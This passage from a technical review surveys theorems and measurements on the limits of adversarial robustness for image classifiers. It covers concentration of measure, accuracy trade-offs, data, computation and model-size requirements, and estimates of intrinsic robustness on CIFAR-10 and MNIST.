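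The limit disappears if the error rate is exactly zero, and Gilmer and colleagues achieved this with a network trained on 50 million points. Its decision boundary was an ellipsoid, which suits separating spheres. When the same design was trained on only a million points, it made no errors on 20 million test points, but its boundary was wrong along most of its axes and adversarial examples existed. On this dataset, the obstacle is residual error too rare for ordinary testing to detect. The result is less encouraging for photographs, where nobody knows the exact shape of the classes in advance.

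Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, extended the argument to every concentrated space. They define α(b) as the largest share of the space that can lie farther than b from a region covering at least half the space. They prove that if a classifier's error rate is greater than α(b), an attacker who can move each input by a distance of up to b can cause an error on more than half of all inputs.

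The proof is by contradiction. Suppose at most half of all inputs were within b of an error. The remaining inputs would make up at least half the space, so their b-expansion would miss at most α(b) of it. Since the errors take up more than α(b), the expansion would contain at least one of them. One of the remaining inputs would then be within b of an error, although all of them are farther than b from every error by definition. An attacker can therefore reach an error from more than half of all inputs, and a second expansion raises that share to nearly all.

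This theorem uses the true-label definition, under which a perfect classifier has no adversarial examples. It applies to any input made of independent parts, if the attacker's budget is the number of parts changed. For a classifier with a 1% error rate on inputs of 3,072 independent values, changing 128 well-chosen values is enough to cause errors on at least half of inputs. The values in a photograph are far from independent, and Mahloujifar and colleagues left open whether real images are concentrated. (Researchers later tried to measure this.)

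### Smooth generators and noisy classes

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) assumes that images come from a smooth generator, which turns d random Gaussian numbers into an image. Smooth means that a small change to the numbers makes only a small change to the image. Many image-generating networks work roughly like this. If moving the numbers by a distance t moves the image by at most L·t, and no class takes up more than half the data, then a change of length 2L is enough to change the classifier's prediction on more than 80% of images. The theorem counts any changed prediction as a success for the attacker, so it covers even perfect classifiers. The paper also proves that two classifiers that rarely disagree must share many of their adversarial examples, which may help to explain transfer attacks.

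They then applied the theorem to a generator trained on CIFAR-10 with d = 100. It showed that, for any classifier, changes no longer than a tenth of a typical image's length can alter the answer on at least 25% of images. For a mid-grey picture, that is a length of about 2.8, more than five times the usual ℓ2 budget. The theorem does not rule out classifiers far more robust than the ones they tested. Changes of only 0.2% of the typical length, fifty times smaller than the theorem's limit, were enough to fool an adversarially trained network on a quarter of the images.

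The result also applies to people, since human vision classifies pictures too. Fawzi and colleagues point out that if small changes do not fool people, then no smooth generator with very many random inputs can describe natural images. Similar reasoning applies to any theorem that covers all classifiers. If people are robust at a given perturbation budget, at least one of the theorem's assumptions must be false for photographs at that budget. The same is true of theorems that cover only classifiers with some errors, because people make errors.

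Dohmatob (2018), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, proved a more general theorem that includes much of the earlier work as special cases. It requires each class to satisfy Talagrand's transport inequality. Roughly, this means that if the class's distribution is hard to tell apart from another one, probability doesn't have to move far to turn one into the other. The scale of this distance is set by a number σ, which acts as the class's natural noise level. Gaussian distributions and uniform distributions over a sphere or a cube satisfy the condition.

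If a classifier has an error rate e on the class, the theorem sets a threshold of σ√(2 ln(1/e)) for the attacker's budget ε. When ε exceeds this threshold, robust accuracy is at most exp(−(ε − threshold)²/(2σ²)). Because the threshold depends on the logarithm of 1/e, lowering the error rate raises it only slightly, and it becomes infinite only when the error rate is exactly zero.

The size of σ depends heavily on whether the values in a picture vary together. Suppose that a class consists of 3,072 independent Gaussian values, each with a standard deviation of 0.25. Then σ is 0.25, and for a classifier with 1% errors the threshold is an ℓ2 length of 0.76. At a length of 1.5, robust accuracy is at most about 1%. Now suppose that the pictures also differ in overall brightness, which shifts all the values together with a standard deviation of 0.1. The class now varies much more in that direction,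 so σ rises to about 5.5 and the threshold to about 17. The theorem gives no guarantee below the threshold, so it no longer limits robust accuracy at any budget of practical interest.

Dohmatob also states an ℓ∞ version, in which the threshold shrinks by a factor of √n. This version cannot hold for all classifiers. Suppose each example in a class consists of 3,072 independent standard Gaussian values, and a classifier errs only when the first value exceeds 2.33, which happens 1% of the time. For an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, the stated bound limits robust accuracy to at most about 4%. But the attacker can raise the first value by only 0.1, which increases the error rate from 1% to 1.3%. As with the cube, changing the other values doesn't help an ℓ∞ attacker when the classifier depends on only one.

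| Theorem | Data | Classifiers covered | The attacker succeeds if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafahi and colleagues | Any classes on a sphere or in a cube without very high density | All, for classes given at most half the space | The prediction differs from the original label |
| Gilmer and colleagues | Even spread over two concentric spheres | Those with some errors | The changed point, still on its sphere, is misclassified |
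| Fawzi and colleagues | Output of a smooth generator fed Gaussian noise | All; strongest if no class exceeds half the data | The prediction changes |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | Any concentrated space | Those with enough errors | The prediction differs from the changed input's true label |
| Dohmatob | Classes that satisfy Talagrand's inequality | Those with some errors on the class | The prediction differs from the original label |

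### Enlarged digits

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues note that the 2018 results do not directly address the role of input dimension. Shafahi and colleagues argue against an impression these theorems can give, that images are vulnerable because they have many pixels. They imagine enlarging every MNIST digit by replacing each pixel with a b×b block of identical pixels. With b = 2, a 28×28 digit becomes 56×56, which quadruples the number of dimensions.

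They prove that this only rescales the fundamental limit. If every classifier of small digits is vulnerable to ℓ2 changes of length ε on some share of images, then every classifier of enlarged digits is vulnerable to changes of length bε on at least the same share, and the reverse holds. The enlarged image also has b times the ℓ2 length, so the change is the same size relative to the image.

To prove one direction, we can turn any classifier of enlarged digits into a classifier of small ones by enlarging each small digit first. By assumption, changes of length ε fool this new classifier. Once enlarged, those changes have length bε and fool the original classifier. For the other direction, we can turn any classifier of small digits into a classifier of enlarged ones by averaging each block into one pixel first. By assumption, changes of length bε fool this new classifier. Averaging shrinks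 those changes to length at most ε, and the shrunken changes fool the small-digit classifier.

Extra pixels that carry no new information therefore do not make the problem harder. In the cube theorem, enlarging the digits makes the class more concentrated, and the rise in U_c cancels the effect of the larger budget. Ordinary training still produced classifiers that were much easier to fool on enlarged digits. Since the limit had not changed, that weakness came from the training. With adversarial training, doubling the width of the images roughly doubled the change a classifier could withstand, as the theorem would suggest.

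Shafahi and colleagues then compared 56×56 digits with CIFAR-10 pictures, which have almost the same dimension (3,136 and 3,072 values). The CIFAR-10 classifiers were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. The researchers attribute this at least partly to the greater variety of the photographs, which spreads each class more thinly and lowers U_c. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment compares trained classifiers and cannot measure the limits themselves. Robust accuracy on the same CIFAR-10 photographs has risen a good deal since 2018, so some of the gap must have been due to training.

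### Ways around the theorems

Shafahi and colleagues list several ways a defence could escape their bounds. The most important is that the data may be concentrated. If a class of images lies on a low-dimensional surface inside the cube, its density is infinite and the theorems do not apply. Shafahi and colleagues reply that adding a little random noise to each pixel thickens the surface, and that one can then apply the theorem to the noisy data.

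The reply is correct in principle but makes little numerical difference. If 100 of the 3,072 values determine all the others, and noise then moves each of the others by up to 8/255 in either direction, the peak density is still above 10^3,500. The cube theorem then guarantees nothing until the attacker's ℓ2 budget reaches about 51, and opposite corners of the cube are only 55 apart.

In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) argue that when data lie on a low-dimensional surface in a high-dimensional space, an attacker has many directions in which to move off the surface. A classifier can label the surface correctly and still be wrong just beside it, where it has seen no data. This explains why ordinary training produces vulnerable models, but it doesn't imply that all models must be vulnerable. They also prove that, given a dense enough sample of the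 surface, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example is robust, and so is one trained on small balls around the data. However, they show that adversarial training can require a large number of examples.

A classifier could also answer "I don't know" over most of the cube. The labelled regions might then be small and too far apart for a slight change to move a picture from one label to another. An attacker could still make the system refuse by pushing pictures into the "don't know" region. How much this matters depends on the use. For a door lock that opens on a recognised face, refusing is much better than admitting a stranger, but a car that cannot identify the object ahead still has a problem.

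The last escape is computational, since adversarial examples may exist without anyone being able to find them. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, show that blind search, at least, is hopeless in high dimensions. Suppose that a picture is at a distance ε from a flat border between two answers, and that someone adds random noise drawn evenly from a ball of radius δ. The probability that the noise crosses the border is at most

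½ · (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2)

For n = 3,072 and a ball whose radius is ten times the distance to the border, this is about one in ten million. Because most of the sphere lies in a thin band around the equator, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the direction of the border, and very little of the noise moves the input towards it.

Their CIFAR-10 experiments used networks that each distinguished two classes. A small chosen change could fool these networks on about 90% of test pictures. For each vulnerable picture, the researchers tried 2,000 random changes, with lengths up to a set multiple of the smallest attack they had found. When the limit was five times the attack's length, at least one random change fooled the network on 2.6% of these pictures. When it was ten times, at least one did so on 41%, whereas the formula predicts at most about one picture in 5,000. Either the real borders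 are not flat that far out, or the attacks had missed much smaller changes. On ImageNet, where pictures have far more values, random changes up to ten times the attack's length succeeded on only 1.4% to 2.5% of vulnerable pictures.

A model can therefore pass a demanding test with random noise and still be easy to attack. Training on noisy pictures left the networks about as vulnerable and made them much less accurate. None of this protects a model from an attacker who can compute gradients. In the simple case that Sutton and colleagues analyse, with two overlapping balls of data, the gradient points straight at the border. Their theorem assumes that the picture is close to a border, so it explains why adversarial examples are hard to find by chance but does not show that they must exist.

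Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the question in their title, whether adversarial examples are inevitable, is "ill-posed". They say every classification problem has some limit on robustness, but the limit depends on the data, the attacker's strength and how one measures a change. They add that nobody can know the exact distribution of real images, and suspect that the limits for complex images may be far worse than one would intuitively expect. At the perturbation budgets in common use, their formulas neither support nor refute that suspicion, because even mild concentration of the data makes the bounds vacuous and leaves the true limit unknown.

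## Theorems about the price of robustness, 2018 to 2021

Even if a robust classifier for photographs exists, developers may be unable to build it. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) lists four possible explanations for why defences had failed: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or researchers have not yet found the right method. The concentration theorems concern only the first explanation. Other theorems of the period allow robust classifiers to exist and quantify the accuracy they lose or the extra training data, computation or model size they need. A defence can work despite these drawbacks, so it matters how large they are and whether they occur with real data.

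### Accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One reliable feature equals y with probability p, say 95%, and otherwise equals −y. The other d features are weak, each drawn from a Gaussian with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small. With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, any one of them predicts y barely better than a coin toss. But their average has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time.

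An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 2η, here 0.06, can shift the mean of every weak feature from 0.03 to −0.03. The average then gives the wrong label 99.9% of the time. The reliable feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot flip its sign. The theorem covers every possible classifier for this task. If clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, robust accuracy is at most

δ · p/(1 − p)

With p = 95%, robust accuracy is at most 19δ, so a classifier with 1% clean error has a robust accuracy of at most 19%, and one with 4% clean error at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the reliable feature scores 95% with or without an attack.

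The proof compares attacked inputs with rare clean ones. Suppose the true label is +1 and the reliable feature is right. The attack leaves that feature at +1 and makes the weak features look like those of a −1 input. Clean inputs of exactly this kind also occur, when the label is −1 and the reliable feature is wrong. Together with their mirror images, they make up 5% of clean inputs. A classifier with 1% clean error gets at most a fifth of them wrong, so it follows the weak features on at least four-fifths. It must do the same on the attacked inputs, where the weak features are misleading. That leaves it right on at most a fifth of 95%, which is 19%. (The other 5% of attacked inputs can't raise the total, because getting them right would use up more of the allowed clean errors.)

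The trade-off depends on the details of the construction. If the reliable feature were right 99% of the time, the formula would allow a classifier with 1% clean error to have 99% robust accuracy. Making the weak features stronger would also remove the conflict. With η = 0.1 and the same budget of 0.06, their average under attack would still be four standard deviations on the right side of zero, and a classifier could be over 99.9% accurate with or without the attack. Tsipras and colleagues describe the trade-off as a property of the data distribution and note that it is absent from the concentric spheres of Gilmer and colleagues, where a perfectly accurate classifier is also perfectly robust.

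People seem to be another counterexample, since they can label most attacked photographs correctly. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score below the best models on some benchmarks, perhaps because the models use brittle features that people ignore. If so, a robust classifier would have to give up the accuracy those features provide. The size of this loss for photographs depends partly on how far apart the classes are, which researchers later measured.

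The construction also shows that adversarial training can help. With slightly stronger weak features (η = 0.04 in this example), Tsipras and colleagues prove that ordinary training of a linear classifier gives more than 99% clean accuracy but less than 1% under attack. Adversarial training gives 95% on both, the highest robust accuracy the task allows. Their experiments also suggest that the effect of adversarial training on clean accuracy depends on the amount of data. With few MNIST training digits, it improved clean accuracy, and the benefit faded as they added more.

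### Training data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied a task in which a classifier can be both accurate and robust, but robustness takes more examples than ordinary learning needs. Each class is a round Gaussian cloud in d dimensions, with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. The clouds are centred at θ and −θ, whose entries are typically about 1 in size. If σ is at most a constant times d^(1/4), one labelled example is enough for ordinary learning, using a classifier that checks whether a new input points in roughly the same direction as that example. Up to constant factors, ε²√d examples are enough for robust learning at an ℓ∞ budget of ε, and no learning method can succeed with fewer than ε²√d/log d.

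Suppose the model has d = 3,072 (the dimension of CIFAR-10), σ = 4, and a centre whose entries are all +1 or −1. A classifier built from one example is right on about 99.96% of clean inputs. An attacker with a budget of 0.5 cuts this to about 1.5%, because most of that example is noise and the attacker can exploit every noisy entry. Averaging ten examples removes enough noise to raise robust accuracy to about 99.8%.

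The proof of the lower limit starts with the learner's best estimate of the centre after seeing the training data. As far as anyone can tell from the data, new positive inputs are spread around that estimate and new negative inputs around its opposite. The attacker subtracts the estimate from every positive input and adds it to every negative one. Both classes are then spread around zero in the same way, so no classifier can do better than guess. The attack stays within the budget as long as no entry of the estimate is larger than ε. More data makes the estimate more certain, so its entries grow until the attacker can't cancel them.

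The proof gives an exact bound as well as a growth rate. In the example with 3,072 dimensions, the bound rules nothing out, even for a learner with one training example, but it begins to matter in much higher dimensions. With a million dimensions, σ = 20 and the same budget of 0.5, one training example is still enough for less than 1% ordinary error, but no learner with three can average more than about 50% robust accuracy.

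The number of extra examples needed for robustness also depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues analysed a second task in which every value is +1 or −1 and agrees with a class pattern slightly more often than not. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds every value to +1 or −1 undoes any ℓ∞ change smaller than 1, and it needs only one example. The same kind of rounding makes MNIST easy to defend. The researchers found that adding a similar step to CIFAR-10 networks made no significant difference.

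Their CIFAR-10 results suggest that a shortage of data did limit robustness there. An adversarially trained network classified the training images almost perfectly, even under attack, but had only 47% accuracy on attacked test images. Its accuracy on unaltered test images was about 87%, so most of the failure to generalise was specific to robustness. Developers can respond by training on more data, and they later did so with artificially generated images.

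### Computation

In principle, the amount of data needed is usually manageable. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn prove that if a list of N candidate classifiers includes a robust one, a learner can find one almost as good from a number of examples that grows only with the logarithm of N. The learner checks every candidate against the worst allowed changes to the training examples. For the d-dimensional Gaussian clouds of Schmidt and colleagues, about 2^d candidates are enough, so the number of examples needed is roughly proportional to d. But checking every candidate would take too long, because for d = 3,072 the list has more than 10^900 entries.

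A cleverer method can often avoid such a search, but Bubeck and colleagues built a task where a very broad kind of learner cannot. Inputs from both classes look like Gaussian noise in every direction except a few hidden ones. Along each hidden direction, one class's values cluster around certain points, and the other's cluster in the gaps between them. The researchers chose the clusters so that the average value, the average square, the average cube and many further averages match those of Gaussian noise. Someone who knows the hidden directions can tell the classes apart even after a moderate change to the input, while someone who doesn't know them sees only noise.

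They then added an extra value to each input, 0 for one class and a tiny number ρ for the other. An ordinary learner can read the label from this value. An attacker who can change the input by more than ρ can erase it, so a robust learner has to find the hidden directions. The theorem applies to learners that use the data only through averages, which includes standard training by gradient descent and adversarial training. The number of averages they need grows exponentially with a power of the dimension, even if each average is extremely precise.

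Later the same year, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, extended the result to all efficient learners under a standard cryptographic assumption. The task is to distinguish truly random strings of bits from the output of a generator that looks random to anyone who does not know the two prime factors of a certain large number. Someone who knows the factors can round every value to 0 or 1, which undoes any ℓ∞ change smaller than one half, and then separate the classes quickly. Without the factors, no efficient learner does much better than guessing. As before, adding one value that gives away the label makes the ordinary task easy but leaves the robust one hard.

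These tasks prove that a robust classifier can exist even when efficient learners cannot find it. They do not show that photographs pose such a problem, and Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn call hardness for natural data the most important question they leave open. On the constructed tasks, efficient learners hardly beat chance once the attacker can hide the giveaway value. CIFAR-10 is not that hard, since adversarial training did far better than chance on it even under the best attacks of 2018. Computation may still limit how much further robust accuracy can rise.

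### Choosing a single classifier

Robust learning can also fail because the learner has to pick one classifier from a fixed set. Learning theorists measure the richness of such a set by its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs its members can label in every possible way. If the VC dimension is finite, ordinary learning works with enough data when the learner picks the member with the fewest errors on the training examples. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, proved that the robust version of this method can fail with any amount of data, even when the VC dimension is 1 and the set contains a perfectly robust classifier.

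The counterexample starts from 3m inputs that all have the same correct label. Every classifier in the set labels these inputs correctly but makes errors at hidden points close to m of them, and no two classifiers share such a point. Only 2m of the inputs ever occur in practice. The robust classifier is the one whose errors all lie near the m inputs that never occur. A learner with m examples cannot determine which of the remaining inputs never occur, so it will probably choose a classifier with errors near inputs that do. The set also contains larger versions of this problem for learners with more data.

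Taking a majority vote among any three of the classifiers solves this, because no two are wrong at the same spot and so at least two of the three are always right. The resulting classifier need not belong to the original set, which is why theorists call this improper learning. Montasser and colleagues proved that improper learning achieves robustness for every set with a finite VC dimension. However, their method could require a number of examples that grows exponentially with the VC dimension, and they asked whether a number proportional to the dimension would be enough.

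In August 2026, Montasser's *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* settled the question by showing that a number of training examples proportional to the VC dimension is enough for robust learning. The method is a version of bagging, a standard technique from the 1990s. The learner draws many random samples from the training data, trains a robust classifier on each, and takes a majority vote. But for some sets of classifiers with a VC dimension of 10, a learner that makes fewer than 2,047 training runs can fail however much data it has. For linear classifiers, a number of runs proportional to the VC dimension is enough.

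These methods assume a training procedure that finds the most robust classifier for its training data, but adversarial training only approximates such a procedure. Montasser and colleagues also left open whether the sets of networks that people use have this problem. If they do, relying on a single network could explain part of the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images, and developers could change that.

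### Model size

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a lower limit on the size of a model that fits its training data smoothly. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in the model's output and the ℓ2 length of the change in the input that causes it. A small constant means that small changes to an input have only small effects. Suppose a model with p parameters learns from n examples of d values each. The theorem assumes that the data are concentrated, that the labels contain some random noise, and that no parameter is enormous. If the model fits the labels so closely that it must have memorised some of the noise, its Lipschitz constant is, up to constant and logarithmic factors, at least

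√(nd/p)

For the CIFAR-10 training set, nd is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 1.5×10⁸. Ignoring those factors, a model with 1.5 million parameters has a Lipschitz constant of at least 10, and a constant near 1 requires about 150 million parameters. Fitting the labels without requiring smoothness takes only about 50,000 parameters.

The proof again uses concentration of measure. On concentrated data, a smooth function gives nearly the same output almost everywhere, so it is unlikely to match random labels. For a function with Lipschitz constant L and n labels of +1 or −1, the probability of a match is roughly e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p noticeably different functions. One of them is likely to match the labels only if p is at least about nd/L², which is the law rearranged.

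Ordinary training leaves even networks with more than 150 million parameters easy to fool. This is consistent with the law, which only rules out smooth fits by smaller models. Bubeck and Sellke show that n(d + 1) parameters are enough for a smooth fit by describing a model that stores every training image with its label. The model outputs the stored label at each training image, and the output fades smoothly to zero as the input moves away. For CIFAR-10 this takes about 154 million parameters. On the theorem's idealised data, the model is smooth and fits every training example, but it outputs zero for almost every new input. For a large model to be robust in practice, training therefore has to find a smooth fit among the many jagged ones, and that fit has to be right about new images.

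Size is necessary only under the law's assumptions. If the labels contained no noise, a small and smooth model might fit them perfectly. Even with noisy labels, a developer can stop training before the model starts to memorise the noise. Bubeck and Sellke acknowledge this and cite experiments in which stopping early helped. The concentration assumption matters too. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) argues that general data may require only a number of parameters proportional to n, which for CIFAR-10 could mean tens of thousands instead of 150 million.

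The right value of d is also uncertain, because photographs vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels. Bubeck and Sellke hope that the law holds for a smaller "effective dimension", but call their comparisons with real data highly speculative. For MNIST, they take an effective dimension between 15 and 150, which gives a minimum of roughly one to ten million parameters. In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy on MNIST jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters, and reached about 95% at three million. Bubeck and Sellke consider the law a much better guide than the old rule of one parameter per example. That seems generous, since 200,000 is closer to the old rule's 60,000 than to a million.

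For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke estimate a minimum of 10 to 100 billion parameters, at least ten times the size of the networks that researchers had trained robustly by 2021. They suggest that robust ImageNet models might not exist yet because networks are too small. But they also cite an estimate that ImageNet has an effective dimension of only about 40. Multiplying that by its 14 million images would give a minimum of about 560 million parameters, which is within the range of networks already in use.

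*Does Order Matter* (2026) reports that other researchers have since extended the law from squared error to the losses common in classification. A smooth fit to the training set is still not the same as robust accuracy on new images, and in 2021 Bubeck and Sellke described the relation between the two as an open problem.

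## Measuring the limits on real data, 2019 to 2023

The concentration theorems of 2018 make assumptions about how images are distributed among possible inputs, and nobody knew at the time whether photographs satisfy those assumptions. From 2019, researchers tried to estimate the limits from image datasets. For commonly used perturbation sizes, their estimates allow for classifiers far more robust than any that developers had trained. Most of this work shows that such classifiers could exist, but not how to train one.

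### The concentration function

A classifier's error region is the set of inputs it gets wrong. Under the true-label definition, an attacker who can change an input by up to ε succeeds on exactly the inputs within ε of this region. These inputs make up the region's ε-expansion. Among classifiers with a given error rate, the most robust is therefore the one whose error region has the smallest ε-expansion.

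The concentration function h(α, ε) measures this. Take every region that covers at least a share α of inputs, expand each by ε, and h is the smallest share of inputs that any of the expansions covers. For classifiers with a clean error of at least α, the intrinsic robustness is exactly

1 − h(α, ε)

For standard Gaussian data and an ℓ2 budget, the slowest-growing region is a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary. Then h(α, ε) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. If α is 5% and ε is one standard deviation, h is about 26%, so no classifier with 5% clean error can have robust accuracy above 74%.

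Nobody has such a formula for photographs, so researchers search for slow-growing regions instead. These searches can refute a claim that the maximum robust accuracy is low, but they can't establish one. If researchers find a region that covers 5% of images and grows to 18%, then a classifier with 5% clean error and 82% robust accuracy exists in principle, and the true maximum may be higher. If they find only fast-growing regions, a better search might still find a slow-growing one.

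### Searching for slow-growing regions

Mahloujifar and colleagues developed the first general method in 2019, in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*. They had only a sample of images, and a very flexible region can wind through the gaps between them and seem to grow slowly just because the sample contains nothing nearby. When they tried regions defined by neural networks, the results on the images used for the search did not carry over to new ones.

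They therefore used simple shapes. For ℓ2 budgets, the error region was a set of balls. For ℓ∞ budgets, it was everything outside a set of boxes drawn around dense clusters of images:

1. Rank the images by the distance to their 50th-nearest neighbour, and keep a share q of them, those in the densest areas.
2. Group these images into T clusters and put a box around each.
3. Count the images outside all the boxes, which are in the error region.
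4. Shrink every box by ε on each side and count again, which gives the size of the expansion.
5. Adjust q to find the slowest-growing region that still covers at least a share α of the images.

The researchers then measured the chosen region on separate test images. They proved that the best region of this kind approaches the true optimum as the numbers of boxes and images grow together. However, the search may not find that region.

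On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, they found a region that covered 5.94% of test images and grew to 18.13% when expanded by that distance. The best trained model they compared it with, the network of Mądry and colleagues, had an error of 12.70% on clean images and 52.96% under attack. They also looked for a region about as large as the network's clean error, and found one that covered 14.22% of test images and grew to 29.21%. Concentration of measure could therefore account for at most about half of the network's errors under attack.

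For MNIST at a budget of 0.3, by contrast, the region grew from 1.35% to 8.28%, and the network of Mądry and colleagues had an error of 10.70% under attack. Mahloujifar and colleagues took this as a sign that the MNIST network was already close to the limit.

Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, found that the near-match on MNIST came from a weak search. They first tried the box method on artificial Gaussian data with 784 independent values, where they knew the right answer. With a region of about 5% and an ℓ∞ budget of one standard deviation, the optimal region grows to 26%, but the best region the box method found grew to 90%.

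Their own method uses half-spaces. The expansion of a half-space is another half-space, and a simple formula gives the distance from any image to its boundary. The method chooses the half-space's direction from candidates given by principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the directions in which data vary most. Images should differ a lot along the chosen direction, but an attacker should be able to move them only a little. On the Gaussian data, the resulting region grew to 26.4%, almost exactly the optimum.

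Overall brightness shows why this works for photographs. Suppose average brightness follows a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a classifier is wrong about the darkest 5% of pictures. An attacker who can change every pixel value by up to 8/255 can lower a picture's average brightness by at most 0.031. That is enough to move only about another 4% of pictures into the error region, so the error rate rises from 5% to about 9%.

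The regions that Prescott and colleagues found in real data grew even less. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the error region grew from 5.22% to 6.28%. This result raised the estimate of attainable robust accuracy from about 82% to above 93%. On MNIST at 0.3, the region grew from 1.25% to 1.75%. A classifier with a 5% clean error can't have a robust accuracy above 95%, so on CIFAR-10 concentration of measure lowers the maximum by little more than one percentage point. Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration is not an important cause of the vulnerability of existing classifiers on these benchmarks. Their evidence is strong, because they tested on 30,000 images and a single slow-growing region is enough to support the conclusion.

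This result is weaker evidence that anyone can build a classifier with 93% robust accuracy. The classifier in the argument correctly labels every image outside the half-space, so building it would require knowing the true label of each one, including attacked images. Both groups of researchers note that learning such a classifier may be very hard or even infeasible.

### Errors on ambiguous images

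Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, raised a different objection. The concentration function depends only on the images, so randomly reassigning all the labels would not change it. The slowest-growing region may also be one where no sensible classifier would make errors.

They proved that this happens when the data form two equal Gaussian clouds, one for each class. The slowest-growing region is then a half-space on the far side of one cloud, where the correct label is most obvious. Suppose each cloud's centre is two standard deviations from the border between the classes. A half-space there that covers 1% of all inputs grows to 3.0% when it expands by half a standard deviation, while a strip along the border that starts at 1% grows to about 7.5%. Real classifiers tend to make errors near the border, so the half-space overstates what they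 could achieve.

To locate the border in CIFAR-10, Zhang and Evans used CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which many people labelled each of the 10,000 test images. They defined the label uncertainty of an image as

1 − (share of people who chose the official label) + (largest share who chose any other label)

If 90% of people choose the official label "cat" and 10% choose "dog", the uncertainty is 0.2. If people split evenly between the two, it is 1, and if everyone chooses "dog", it is 2. More than 80% of the images scored below 0.1. The images that the best robust models got wrong had an average uncertainty between 0.17 and 0.23, compared with less than 0.1 for the whole test set.

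Zhang and Evans then searched for slow-growing regions with an average uncertainty of at least 0.17. For a clean error of about 8%, they estimated that the highest possible robust accuracy at 8/255 is about 82%, compared with 90% when they ignored the labels. The best trained model at the time reached 66%. For a clean error of 5%, however, the labels made little difference. The estimates were 91.0% with the labels and 92.4% without them, a gap not much larger than the variation between repeated runs.

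| CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | Clean error | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Region outside boxes (2019) | 5.9% | 81.9% |
| Larger region outside boxes (2019) | 14.2% | 70.8% |
| Half-space (2021) | 5.2% | 93.7% |
| Region of more ambiguous images (2021) | 4.9% | 91.0% |
| Larger region of more ambiguous images (2021) | about 8% | about 82% |
| Network of Mądry and colleagues, under attack | 12.7% | 47.0% |
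| Best trained model in 2021, under attack | about 8% | 66% |

Zhang and Evans overstate their result when they describe 82% as the most one can hope for at that error rate. Their figure comes from the best region their search found, and a better search could raise it, as happened with the earlier 82% figure. The requirement that errors fall on ambiguous images also reflects how models behaved in 2021 and need not hold for later ones.

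Ambiguous images account for only a small part of the failures. Zhang and Evans let one robust model abstain on the 2% of test images with the highest uncertainty. Its robust accuracy on the rest was 60.4%, up from 59.5% on the full set. If the model had failed on every one of the ambiguous images, excluding them would have raised accuracy to 60.7%, so it had failed on roughly 85% of them. But it also failed on almost 40% of the others, most of which people find easy to label.

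### Pairs of images from different classes

The estimates so far use the true-label definition and assume that the classifier makes some errors on clean images. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) uses the original-label definition and doesn't need that assumption. If a cat picture and a dog picture are within 2ε of each other, an attacker can change both into the same picture halfway between them. A classifier can give that picture only one label, so it gets at least one of the two wrong.

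The lowest possible error therefore depends on how many such pairs one can form without using any picture twice. With 1,000 cats and 1,000 dogs, 100 separate pairs would force at least 100 errors, or 5% of the total. Bhagoji and colleagues proved that this bound is exact, in the sense that some classifier achieves it if one forms as many pairs as possible. For general distributions they used optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as cheaply as possible. Moving a cat onto a dog costs nothing if the two are within 2ε of each other, and 1 otherwise. If the two classes are equally common and the cheapest plan has an average cost of C, the lowest possible error under attack is

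(1 − C)/2

When two classes are round Gaussian clouds, the best attack shifts each cloud towards the other. If each centre is three standard deviations from the midpoint, the best classifier misclassifies 0.13% of clean inputs. An attacker who can move each input by up to one standard deviation in ℓ2 distance raises the lowest possible error to 2.3%.

Dohmatob's *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) derived related bounds that also apply to classifiers with no errors on clean inputs. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) credits Bhagoji and colleagues with pioneering the transport approach and describes later work that extended it from two classes to many.

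Bhagoji and colleagues applied their method to MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The gap between the error of trained classifiers and the theoretical minimum widened as the perturbation budget grew, most of all on CIFAR-10. At the usual ℓ∞ budgets, the method gives a minimum error of zero or close to zero, because the datasets contain almost no pairs of differently labelled images close enough for perturbations of that size to make them identical.

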